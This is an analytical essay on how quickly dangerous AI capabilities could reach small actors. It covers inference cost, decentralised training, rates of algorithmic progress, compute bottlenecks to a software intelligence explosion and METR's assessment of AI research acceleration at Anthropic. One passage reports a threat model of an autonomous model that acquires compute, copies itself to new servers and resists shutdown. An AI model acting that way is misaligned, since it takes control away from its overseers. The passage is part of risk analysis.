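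Inference scaling means using more compute each time a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A small actor can do this without training anything, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) observes that steady gains in score require exponentially more compute. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest setting of o1. That setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 to have an untrained person solve it.

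A price of $3,000 would rule out most commercial uses, but someone who wants one dangerous answer, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, may be willing to pay it.

The price also fell much faster than expected. Forethought estimated that a thousandfold fall would take about five years, with better algorithms cutting the price threefold each year and chips getting 1.4 times cheaper each year. Instead, the price fell more than 5,000-fold in less than two years. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version of the benchmark, higher than o3's 88%, at $0.52 a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. However, this is one popular benchmark, and developers may have trained later models on similar puzzles.

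### Training without a large data centre

An actor who can't afford a data centre might borrow other people's machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread one training run over several of their own sites from communities that train a model together over the internet. Barnett worries that a monitor who looks for large clusters could miss both the small sites and the online communities.

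The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the machines that hold copies of the model exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years. Developers reduce the communication by letting each machine take many training steps between exchanges (up to 500 in one experiment) and by compressing the updates.

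In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone could join or leave, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which excludes hobbyists. The model performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on several tests of common sense.

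In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) came closer to having ordinary people train a model at home. They divided the model's layers into seven stages, so each worker had to hold only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data-centre system.

Both runs were small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Covenant-72B and 2.6 × 10^22 for the home-computer run. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. Compute for decentralised runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but the researchers doubted that volunteers would assemble enough machines to catch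 up this decade.

They may not need to catch up for Barnett's purposes. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached a speed that would deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But spreading out the work wastes compute. Training at eight sites instead of one reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Distributed training hides and pools computing power but doesn't reduce the amount a model needs.

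### How long the wait could be

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times the compute of Covenant-72B. How long will it be before 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce it?

The lower figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty on which Barnett bases his plan. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3. The proposal equates 10^22 FLOP with about a week on 16 H100s, so a run at the limit would take about 31 of these chips a year. At $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the original run costs about $330 million and the later one about $670,000. Even if the true price is four times higher, a small company could pay for the later run.

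The compute has to fall by a factor of 500. If better methods divide it by *r* every year, this takes ln(500)/ln(*r*) years. The last column of the table also assumes that chips become 1.4 times cheaper each year, and gives the time until the cost has fallen 500-fold.

| Yearly saving from better methods | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until the cost falls 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 | 6.0 |
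| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 20-fold | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 200-fold | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The top of the 3-fold to 60-fold range that Barnett cites comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its author expects about 20-fold progress in the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200. Researchers measure these rates in very different ways, and depending on the method, governments have nearly six years to prepare or only eighteen months.

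The calculation assumes that the target capability stays the same and that savings measured on ordinary benchmarks apply to it. The same capability may become less dangerous over time. A model that can break into most networks today would do less harm after defenders had repaired the flaws it exploits.

It also assumes a constant rate, but the easy savings could run out, or AI systems could start to find new ones faster than people do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence that the pace of progress can change. It finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures, though these measures track the best models, not the price of a fixed ability.

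The third assumption, that new methods reach everyone, is the most doubtful. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that leading developers increasingly keep their advances secret, so others learn of them through leaks, from employees who change companies, or by discovering them independently. An actor who receives every improvement two years late waits two years longer than the table shows.

Post-training and distributed training also affect the wait. A commenter on the MIRI post points out that lower estimates can leave out distillation and post-training. If post-training supplied a separate tenfold gain, better methods would only have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 50, and the wait at a 3-fold rate would fall from 5.7 years to 3.6. Adding the same gain to the 60-fold rate would probably count some of it twice. An actor who had to train across 10,000 sites, and lost a factor of six in efficiency,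 would wait 1.6 years longer at the 3-fold rate but only five months longer at the 60-fold rate.

### What changes once a model exists

All these waiting times apply to actors who train the model themselves. Running it takes far less hardware. An ordinary dense model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token. For each token in its data, training also runs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about four more operations per parameter. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took as much computation as generating about 3.3 trillion tokens.

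Training also has to finish within weeks or months, so developers need thousands of chips working at once. A user with a finished model needs enough memory to hold the weights and can wait for the answers.

A developer who finishes a dangerous model therefore already has the hardware to run many copies of it. If training took 10,000 GPUs and one copy runs on eight, the same cluster can run 1,250 copies. Barnett is most worried about this when the model can do AI research, because the copies could then find better algorithms without another large training run and so shorten all the waiting times in the table.

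If the weights leak, or the developer publishes them, anyone with a few suitable GPUs can use that capability immediately. Barnett thinks authorities might still contain a model that had reached only a small group, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

People who download a model can also improve it. The proposed treaty is based on the premise that governments can't stop people from using published weights, so it would instead ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, this is about 3% of the original training compute. Reasoning training that used the full 20% would exceed the limit, but most of the techniques surveyed by Davidson and colleagues that use less compute would not.

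The hardest case on Barnett's list is an autonomous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown. He cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He doubts that even these measures would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

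## The view that scale, data and time keep most actors far away

People who think most actors are far from dangerous capabilities disagree about what an actor who has read all the papers still lacks. Evidence against one answer often doesn't weaken the others.

### Weaker versions come first

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bases his case for gradual progress on incentives. A system that could do most human work would be worth trillions of dollars, so many well-funded groups will try to build one. Before anyone builds a system that does the work well, someone will build one that does it somewhat worse. That system will be valuable too, so its developer will sell it and investors will pay for improvements. By the time a truly dangerous system exists, slightly weaker ones will be in use everywhere, so the last step will be small.

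In a 2018 essay, Christiano applied this to the world economy, predicting that output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even this "slow" path would be extremely fast by historical standards.

Christiano disputes the idea in premise 3 that somebody could close the gap without noticing the danger. If he is right, governments will see what is coming from weaker systems and can tighten controls as the systems improve. He would be wrong if, within months, a small group's system went from commercially worthless to better than the leading developers' systems at most work.

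AI's contribution to AI research has so far grown in visible steps, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. An influential 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. By early 2026, technical workers were telling METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers reported a gain of about fourfold, which is probably an overestimate. The older claim that language models give AI developers no real help is therefore out of date. Christiano's view that progress is continuous still holds, but continuous progress may leave less time than the word suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

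Byrnes expects early versions of a new paradigm to attract little money or attention, which would remove the warning Christiano counts on. Secrecy could also remove it, even without a new paradigm. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that companies might use their best systems to automate AI research instead of selling them widely, so progress that is continuous inside a company could still surprise everyone outside it.

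### Experiments need chips

Even if good ideas matter a lot, hardware may limit how quickly researchers can develop them. Researchers can rarely tell whether a change to a training method will help without testing it, and tests use compute. They can save some compute by designing better tests and stopping bad ones early, but these savings are limited, and eventually adding researchers doesn't help without more chips. And because people find the easiest ideas first, each further improvement takes more tests than the last.

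The dispute has concentrated on a hypothetical software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods faster and faster on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the sceptics' objection in mathematical form before arguing against it. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, *K* the compute for experiments and *Y* the speed of progress, with all three equal to 1 today:

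*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often use the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, the term *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so *Y* cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
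| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research worked the same way, an infinite number of brilliant artificial researchers could make progress only about six times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and wages fell as a share of research costs. We would expect this if companies could replace people with compute, and the resulting estimate is 2.58, well above 1.

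But as models grow, informative experiments may have to grow with them. So Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by how many experiments it could run near the size of a company's largest models. The price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

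If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if each advance makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have produced one, which Whitfill and Wu find unlikely. They can't tell from their data whether the elasticity is above or below 1. They had only 27 observations and no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

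Forethought answers the second model more directly. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs at a given level of capability. Figures from manufacturing describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might also become smarter. When eight human AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, their median answer was six times.

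These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show that there is no bottleneck. Forethought thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Its separate simulations of such an explosion suggest that a year of progress at more than three times today's pace is likely, but that a year at thirty times today's pace would require a new paradigm.

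### Whether AI research can speed itself up

An explosion also requires high enough returns to research. Ho and Whitfill measure these with a quantity *r*, defined so that doubling research inputs multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one; if it is below 1, the process fizzles out.

Between 2022 and 2025, efficiency roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. In a software explosion, however, only labour would grow, and because it has a third of the weight, the effective return drops to about 0.3. Their other estimates, based on numbers of published papers, start above 1 but fall below it after the same correction. Ho and Whitfill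 put little trust in any of these numbers. For example, their measure of inputs leaves out the academic research that companies build on, and including it would probably raise *r*.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Historically, raising the score by one point has taken roughly 15% more effective compute. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which implies that 15% more effort eventually gives 15% more efficiency. On that assumption, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

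One comparison of how close developers are uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if Anthropic's reported fourfold gain was real and came entirely from those 16 points, each point would have added only about 9%.

The result is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the requirement in their formula to about 7% a point. A fourfold gain would exceed that. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, amounts to only about 4% a point and would be too small at either rate. Acceleration may therefore already be self-sustaining if progress is as fast as the highest estimates and AI has made research more than about three times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and they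 don't rule out acceleration becoming self-sustaining soon.

People who hold this view also expect some accelerations to stop early. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each take half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute by a factor of 100 would still leave the run needing just over half as much compute as before. Progress would look very fast for a while, then stall until the other part improved.

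Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability from efficiency, which most earlier models merge. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. A million copies of a weak model might not equal a strong one, just as no number of first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

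In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only humans can do limit research output. If a share α of tasks is automated and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone. With his value of 0.61 for σ, automating half of the tasks can raise output at most sixfold. More capable models raise this limit, but only more efficient ones supply the labour to reach it, so an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

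He calculates one return for capability and one for efficiency, again with 1 as the threshold. The capability return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency return is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% figure comes from a model that covers only the compute that runs the artificial researchers and deliberately leaves out experiments and training. Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency return would fall well below 1 if Ho and Whitfill's threefold correction were applied to it. A software explosion is therefore possible on present evidence, but the published models favour it only when they leave out the compute bottleneck or assume that it is weak.

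### What the bottleneck means for outsiders

All these models describe companies with large clusters and hundreds of researchers. If experiments limit the progress of even these companies, an actor with a few dozen chips looks much further from dangerous capabilities, and the gap in premise 2 is not small for most of the world.

Many important ideas needed few chips, which weakens this inference. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. A team with eight H100s could have developed about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute, usually because they did the same calculation more efficiently. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one eight-chip machine, which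 would cost under $30 at $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on, later tests at larger scale, and the secret methods of closed developers. Training compute, where it wasn't negligible, grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. It may also be hard to tell which of the ideas that need little compute will matter. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that growth in compute may explain more of the measured progress than a steady supply of new ideas does.

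More importantly, only the first discoverer has to pay for the experiments. Once a company publishes a method, readers pay only to run it, even if finding it took thousands of chips. The bottleneck makes outsiders less likely to discover a dangerous method, but it doesn't keep them from getting one that a large developer has already published.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could test whether the bottleneck is real. A company could give randomly chosen researchers much smaller compute budgets, see whether they still found useful methods, and then test whether those methods worked at larger scale. If they did, this part of the sceptical case would be much weaker. But testing at larger scale would require a frontier training run, so few organisations could do it.

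### From a method to its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus more on how long new methods take to have an effect than on how fast methods improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. They argue that a new method has little effect until it becomes a reliable application and people and institutions then change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

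Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every premise about publication and still disagree with the conclusion. They think harm depends on how people deploy a system, so laboratory measurements of an ability are a poor guide to the damage it will do. In their view, society would usually have time to respond during deployment, and many controls would work best at that stage.

Evidence from ordinary businesses still supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Local opposition can also slow data centre construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

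AI adoption has moved faster in software development. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which also doubts a rapid explosion, predicts that AI will become much more reliable at many tasks without transforming any one field, and that "Software will still be software." At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the general claim that AI adoption must take decades no longer holds for the companies that build AI.

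This exception matters because AI research is the only application the feedback loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate on their own while the rest of the economy barely changes. Slow adoption in hospitals and banks would then be weak evidence of how fast research moves inside a laboratory.

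An attacker also does not need wide adoption. A bank that installs an AI system has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and make sure the system works nearly every time, whereas a criminal may need it to work only once. The delay is likely to be longer for biological weapons, which still require materials and laboratory work, than for cyberattacks, where the target is already online. If people with no special organisation behind them caused mass harm within weeks of a model's release, that would be strong evidence against treating AI as a normal technology.

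### Something basic may be missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't acquire a good model of the physical world, a lasting memory or the ability to plan, and that making it larger won't change that. Byrnes also thinks language models are the wrong route, but he expects their replacement to be cheap. People who think most actors are far from dangerous capabilities expect the replacement to take long research, and perhaps a lot of real-world data.

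On this account, the gap in premise 2 is a gap in ideas that more chips won't close. Some of the evidence on automated research is consistent with this. According to developers' release reports, new models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will get good at improving benchmark scores well before they can find the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

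Data may be another obstacle. Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text will probably bring only a one-time gain. But post-training data is easier to produce, and AI systems may learn to design the training tasks themselves, so this obstacle could shrink.

Several specific predictions of failure have turned out to be wrong. Sceptics often cited the first ARC-AGI benchmark as evidence that language models couldn't handle new problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro now solves nearly all of its puzzles. LeCun's general claim is harder to test, because supporters can say after each success that the task didn't require the missing ingredient. A fair test would name in advance the ingredient and a task that needs it. The claim would then fail if a system that was still basically a language model ran a long project in an unfamiliar environment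 without human help.

People who expect a short distance can argue that a system could lack much of what makes human intelligence general and still be dangerous, which is a stronger reply than any benchmark result. Finding flaws in software, for example, requires neither a body nor an understanding of everyday physics. LeCun could therefore be right about human-level intelligence even if known methods are already close to some of the abilities that developers' safety policies cover.

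### One success is enough

Even if the sceptics are right about most actors, a single actor can cause a catastrophe. If 50 groups each had an independent 2% chance of building a dangerous system in a given year, the probability that at least one would succeed that year would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Their chances would not be independent, because groups that all lack the same idea, or are all waiting for the same chips to become cheaper, will tend to fail together. The true probability in this example could therefore be much lower than 64%. Shared obstacles make a sceptic's confidence in quiet years more reasonable, but they also disappear for everyone at about the same time. When the obstacle is a missing idea, the first group to publish it removes the obstacle for the other 49.

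## How fast better methods cut the compute a capability needs

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods and data, mostly determines how long a group that can't afford a large training run has to wait for a capability. Estimates of its speed range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things, but some of the spread is due to uncertainty.

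### Separating methods from compute

Developers usually change their methods, data and budgets all at once, so you can't tell from a better model alone how much each change contributed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to separate these contributions, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results on how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data, and added terms that let the same size and data count for more in later years.

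"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold), and it is the source of the 3-fold figure in Barnett's study of innovation. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its data end before the first reasoning models, it leaves out post-training, and a lower prediction error does not show which practical abilities a model has gained.

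Benchmarks measure practical abilities more directly, but they wear out. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was clearly the better model. Two strong recent models might both answer nearly everything correctly on an easier test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing all models and all benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

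score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

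Nothing in this scale depends on how much compute a model used, so the researchers could bring in compute as a separate step. They assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so compute alone should explain the differences between them. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

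With *k* known, *b* can be calculated for every model. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so capability would have grown by about 0.3 units a year even if training runs had stayed the same size. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The range around this figure runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, because the formula divides by it before taking the exponential. The first Llama generation implies a 5-fold saving, Llama 2 4-fold and Llama 3.1 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. The central estimate depends on twelve models from one company, four from each generation.

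### Catching up and moving ahead

Once someone has built a model with a certain capability, other developers can try to match it with less compute. The rate of catch-up progress is how fast the required compute falls. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, means using better methods to reach capabilities that no model has had before.

MIRI's December 2025 figure of 60-fold is an estimate of the catch-up rate, based on comparing the training compute of models that reached similar scores on broad benchmark measures at different dates. The table gives the author's lower forecast for the coming year, with its 80% interval.

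| Estimate | What it follows | Saving per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods at each date | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, forecast for the coming year | Compute needed to match an earlier model | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

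Catch-up should be faster, partly because a follower can distill a stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute doesn't appear in the student's total. That makes sense for measuring how good the methods are, but distillation still saves a small actor compute, as long as a stronger teacher exists.

The estimate also depends on which models the researchers follow. The most capable model at a given date may lead because it used an enormous amount of compute, while a smaller model may have used its compute more efficiently. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest *b* instead, their central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold. A catch-up estimate similarly looks for the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

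Followers also know that the goal is reachable and which tests people will use to judge them. Knowing the tests makes some of the measured saving doubtful, because a developer can choose training data that resembles the benchmarks. A small model trained this way can match a larger one's scores and still be worse at unfamiliar work. If dangerous tasks are less like the benchmarks than ordinary tasks are, the true catch-up rate for dangerous capabilities will be lower than 20-fold.

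GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 and sold as small and cheap, shows how quickly models can catch up. It scores 1.66 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, slightly above the original GPT-4, which was released sixteen months earlier. Outsiders can't calculate the compute saving exactly because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

A government needs the frontier rate and the growth in spending to estimate when a dangerous capability will first appear. Once the capability exists, the catch-up rate determines how long it stays out of reach for everyone else. Applying MIRI's 60-fold figure to the frontier would lead a government to expect dangerous systems far too soon. If it applied the old 3-fold figure to followers, it could count on a delay that distillation had already removed.

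### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates express progress as a single factor, as if a better method saved the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute requirements might be falling faster for models trained with 10^25 FLOP than for models trained with 10^21, but they had too little data to find out.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption with experiments. Earlier work implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency each had contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Other published innovations, which the team surveyed, added less than another 10-fold. The total is below 100-fold, or less than about 1.5-fold a year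 over the eleven years.

They then trained models at several sizes and found most of the missing gain. The transformer's compute savings over the older LSTM grew with scale, while the benefits of many other innovations changed little. When they extrapolated to the size of modern training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

A made-up example shows how this kind of gain helps small actors less than large ones. Suppose the factor by which a new method cuts compute is 1 (no saving) for a run of 10^18 FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A hobbyist with 10^21 FLOP would get an 8-fold saving, while a company with 10^26 FLOP would get a 256-fold saving. Anyone who applied the company's figure to the hobbyist would overestimate the hobbyist's saving by a factor of 32.

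Evidence from nanochat, the program that matches GPT-2 at a 600th of the original cost, is consistent with slower progress for small models. The cost fell 2.5-fold a year over about seven years. If cheaper chips contributed 1.4-fold a year, better methods and data contributed only about 1.8-fold, well below the 6-fold central estimate for the most capable models. However, this is a single example, and few people have had a strong reason to make GPT-2 cheaper.

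The calculation therefore probably underestimates how long an actor with 10^24 FLOP must wait for a capability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses savings measured largely on big runs and assumes that they hold for runs one five-hundredth the size. If many of the savings are smaller at that scale, the wait is longer than any fixed yearly rate suggests.

Scale-dependence doesn't protect anyone permanently, however, because small actors move to larger runs as chips become cheaper, and the same methods work better there. In the made-up example, a hobbyist who went from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP would have ten times the compute and twice the saving from that method, and so twenty times the effective compute. The transformer also may not be typical of what comes next. Everyone already has it, and a future innovation might work just as well in small runs, as Byrnes expects of his undiscovered algorithm.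 The experiments also provide little evidence about better data, which Millidge considers the main source of progress and which may help small models a great deal.

### What it takes to find a better method

Using a method well can take much more compute than discovering it. The transformer's advantage is greatest in runs about a million times larger than all the experiments in the original paper.

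The transformer is one of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, which lists methods that developers had actually used, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them. Many of the others also took little compute. Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into fragments, took 9 × 10^18 FLOP. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation, took 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

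An innovation that took few operations to develop may still have been inaccessible to anyone without a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, took almost no training compute because its developers only had to run a few steps to see whether it worked, but they needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s to do so. Barnett therefore considered limits on operations as well as limits on hardware. A limit on operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the innovations, the same share as a limit of eight H100s.

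The true share may be higher, since researchers under a strict limit would have designed smaller experiments, stopped bad ones earlier or run their machines for longer. However, Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, and including them would tend to lower the share. His catalogue is also biased towards developers' own ideas. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

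Half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress, because the count gives a minor adjustment to the training procedure the same weight as the transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that one change of architecture produced most of the gain up to 2023, the most important innovation on the list was one that a strict limit would have allowed. Barnett suggests that later studies weight each innovation by how much compute it saves, which would show whether discoveries that took little compute are generally as valuable as those that took a lot.

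The compute used for new methods grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). Chip performance for the same money improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028, excluding those that need almost no training compute, will take 10^24 FLOP, or about $670,000 at $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A small group could then find it hard to test new methods by itself. But 10^24 FLOP is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so many companies and some universities could pay for it.

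### Acceleration at Anthropic

The studies above use data from 2025 or earlier. Newer evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and concerns the frontier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research there.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, internal documents and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

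The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on the redacted evidence, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

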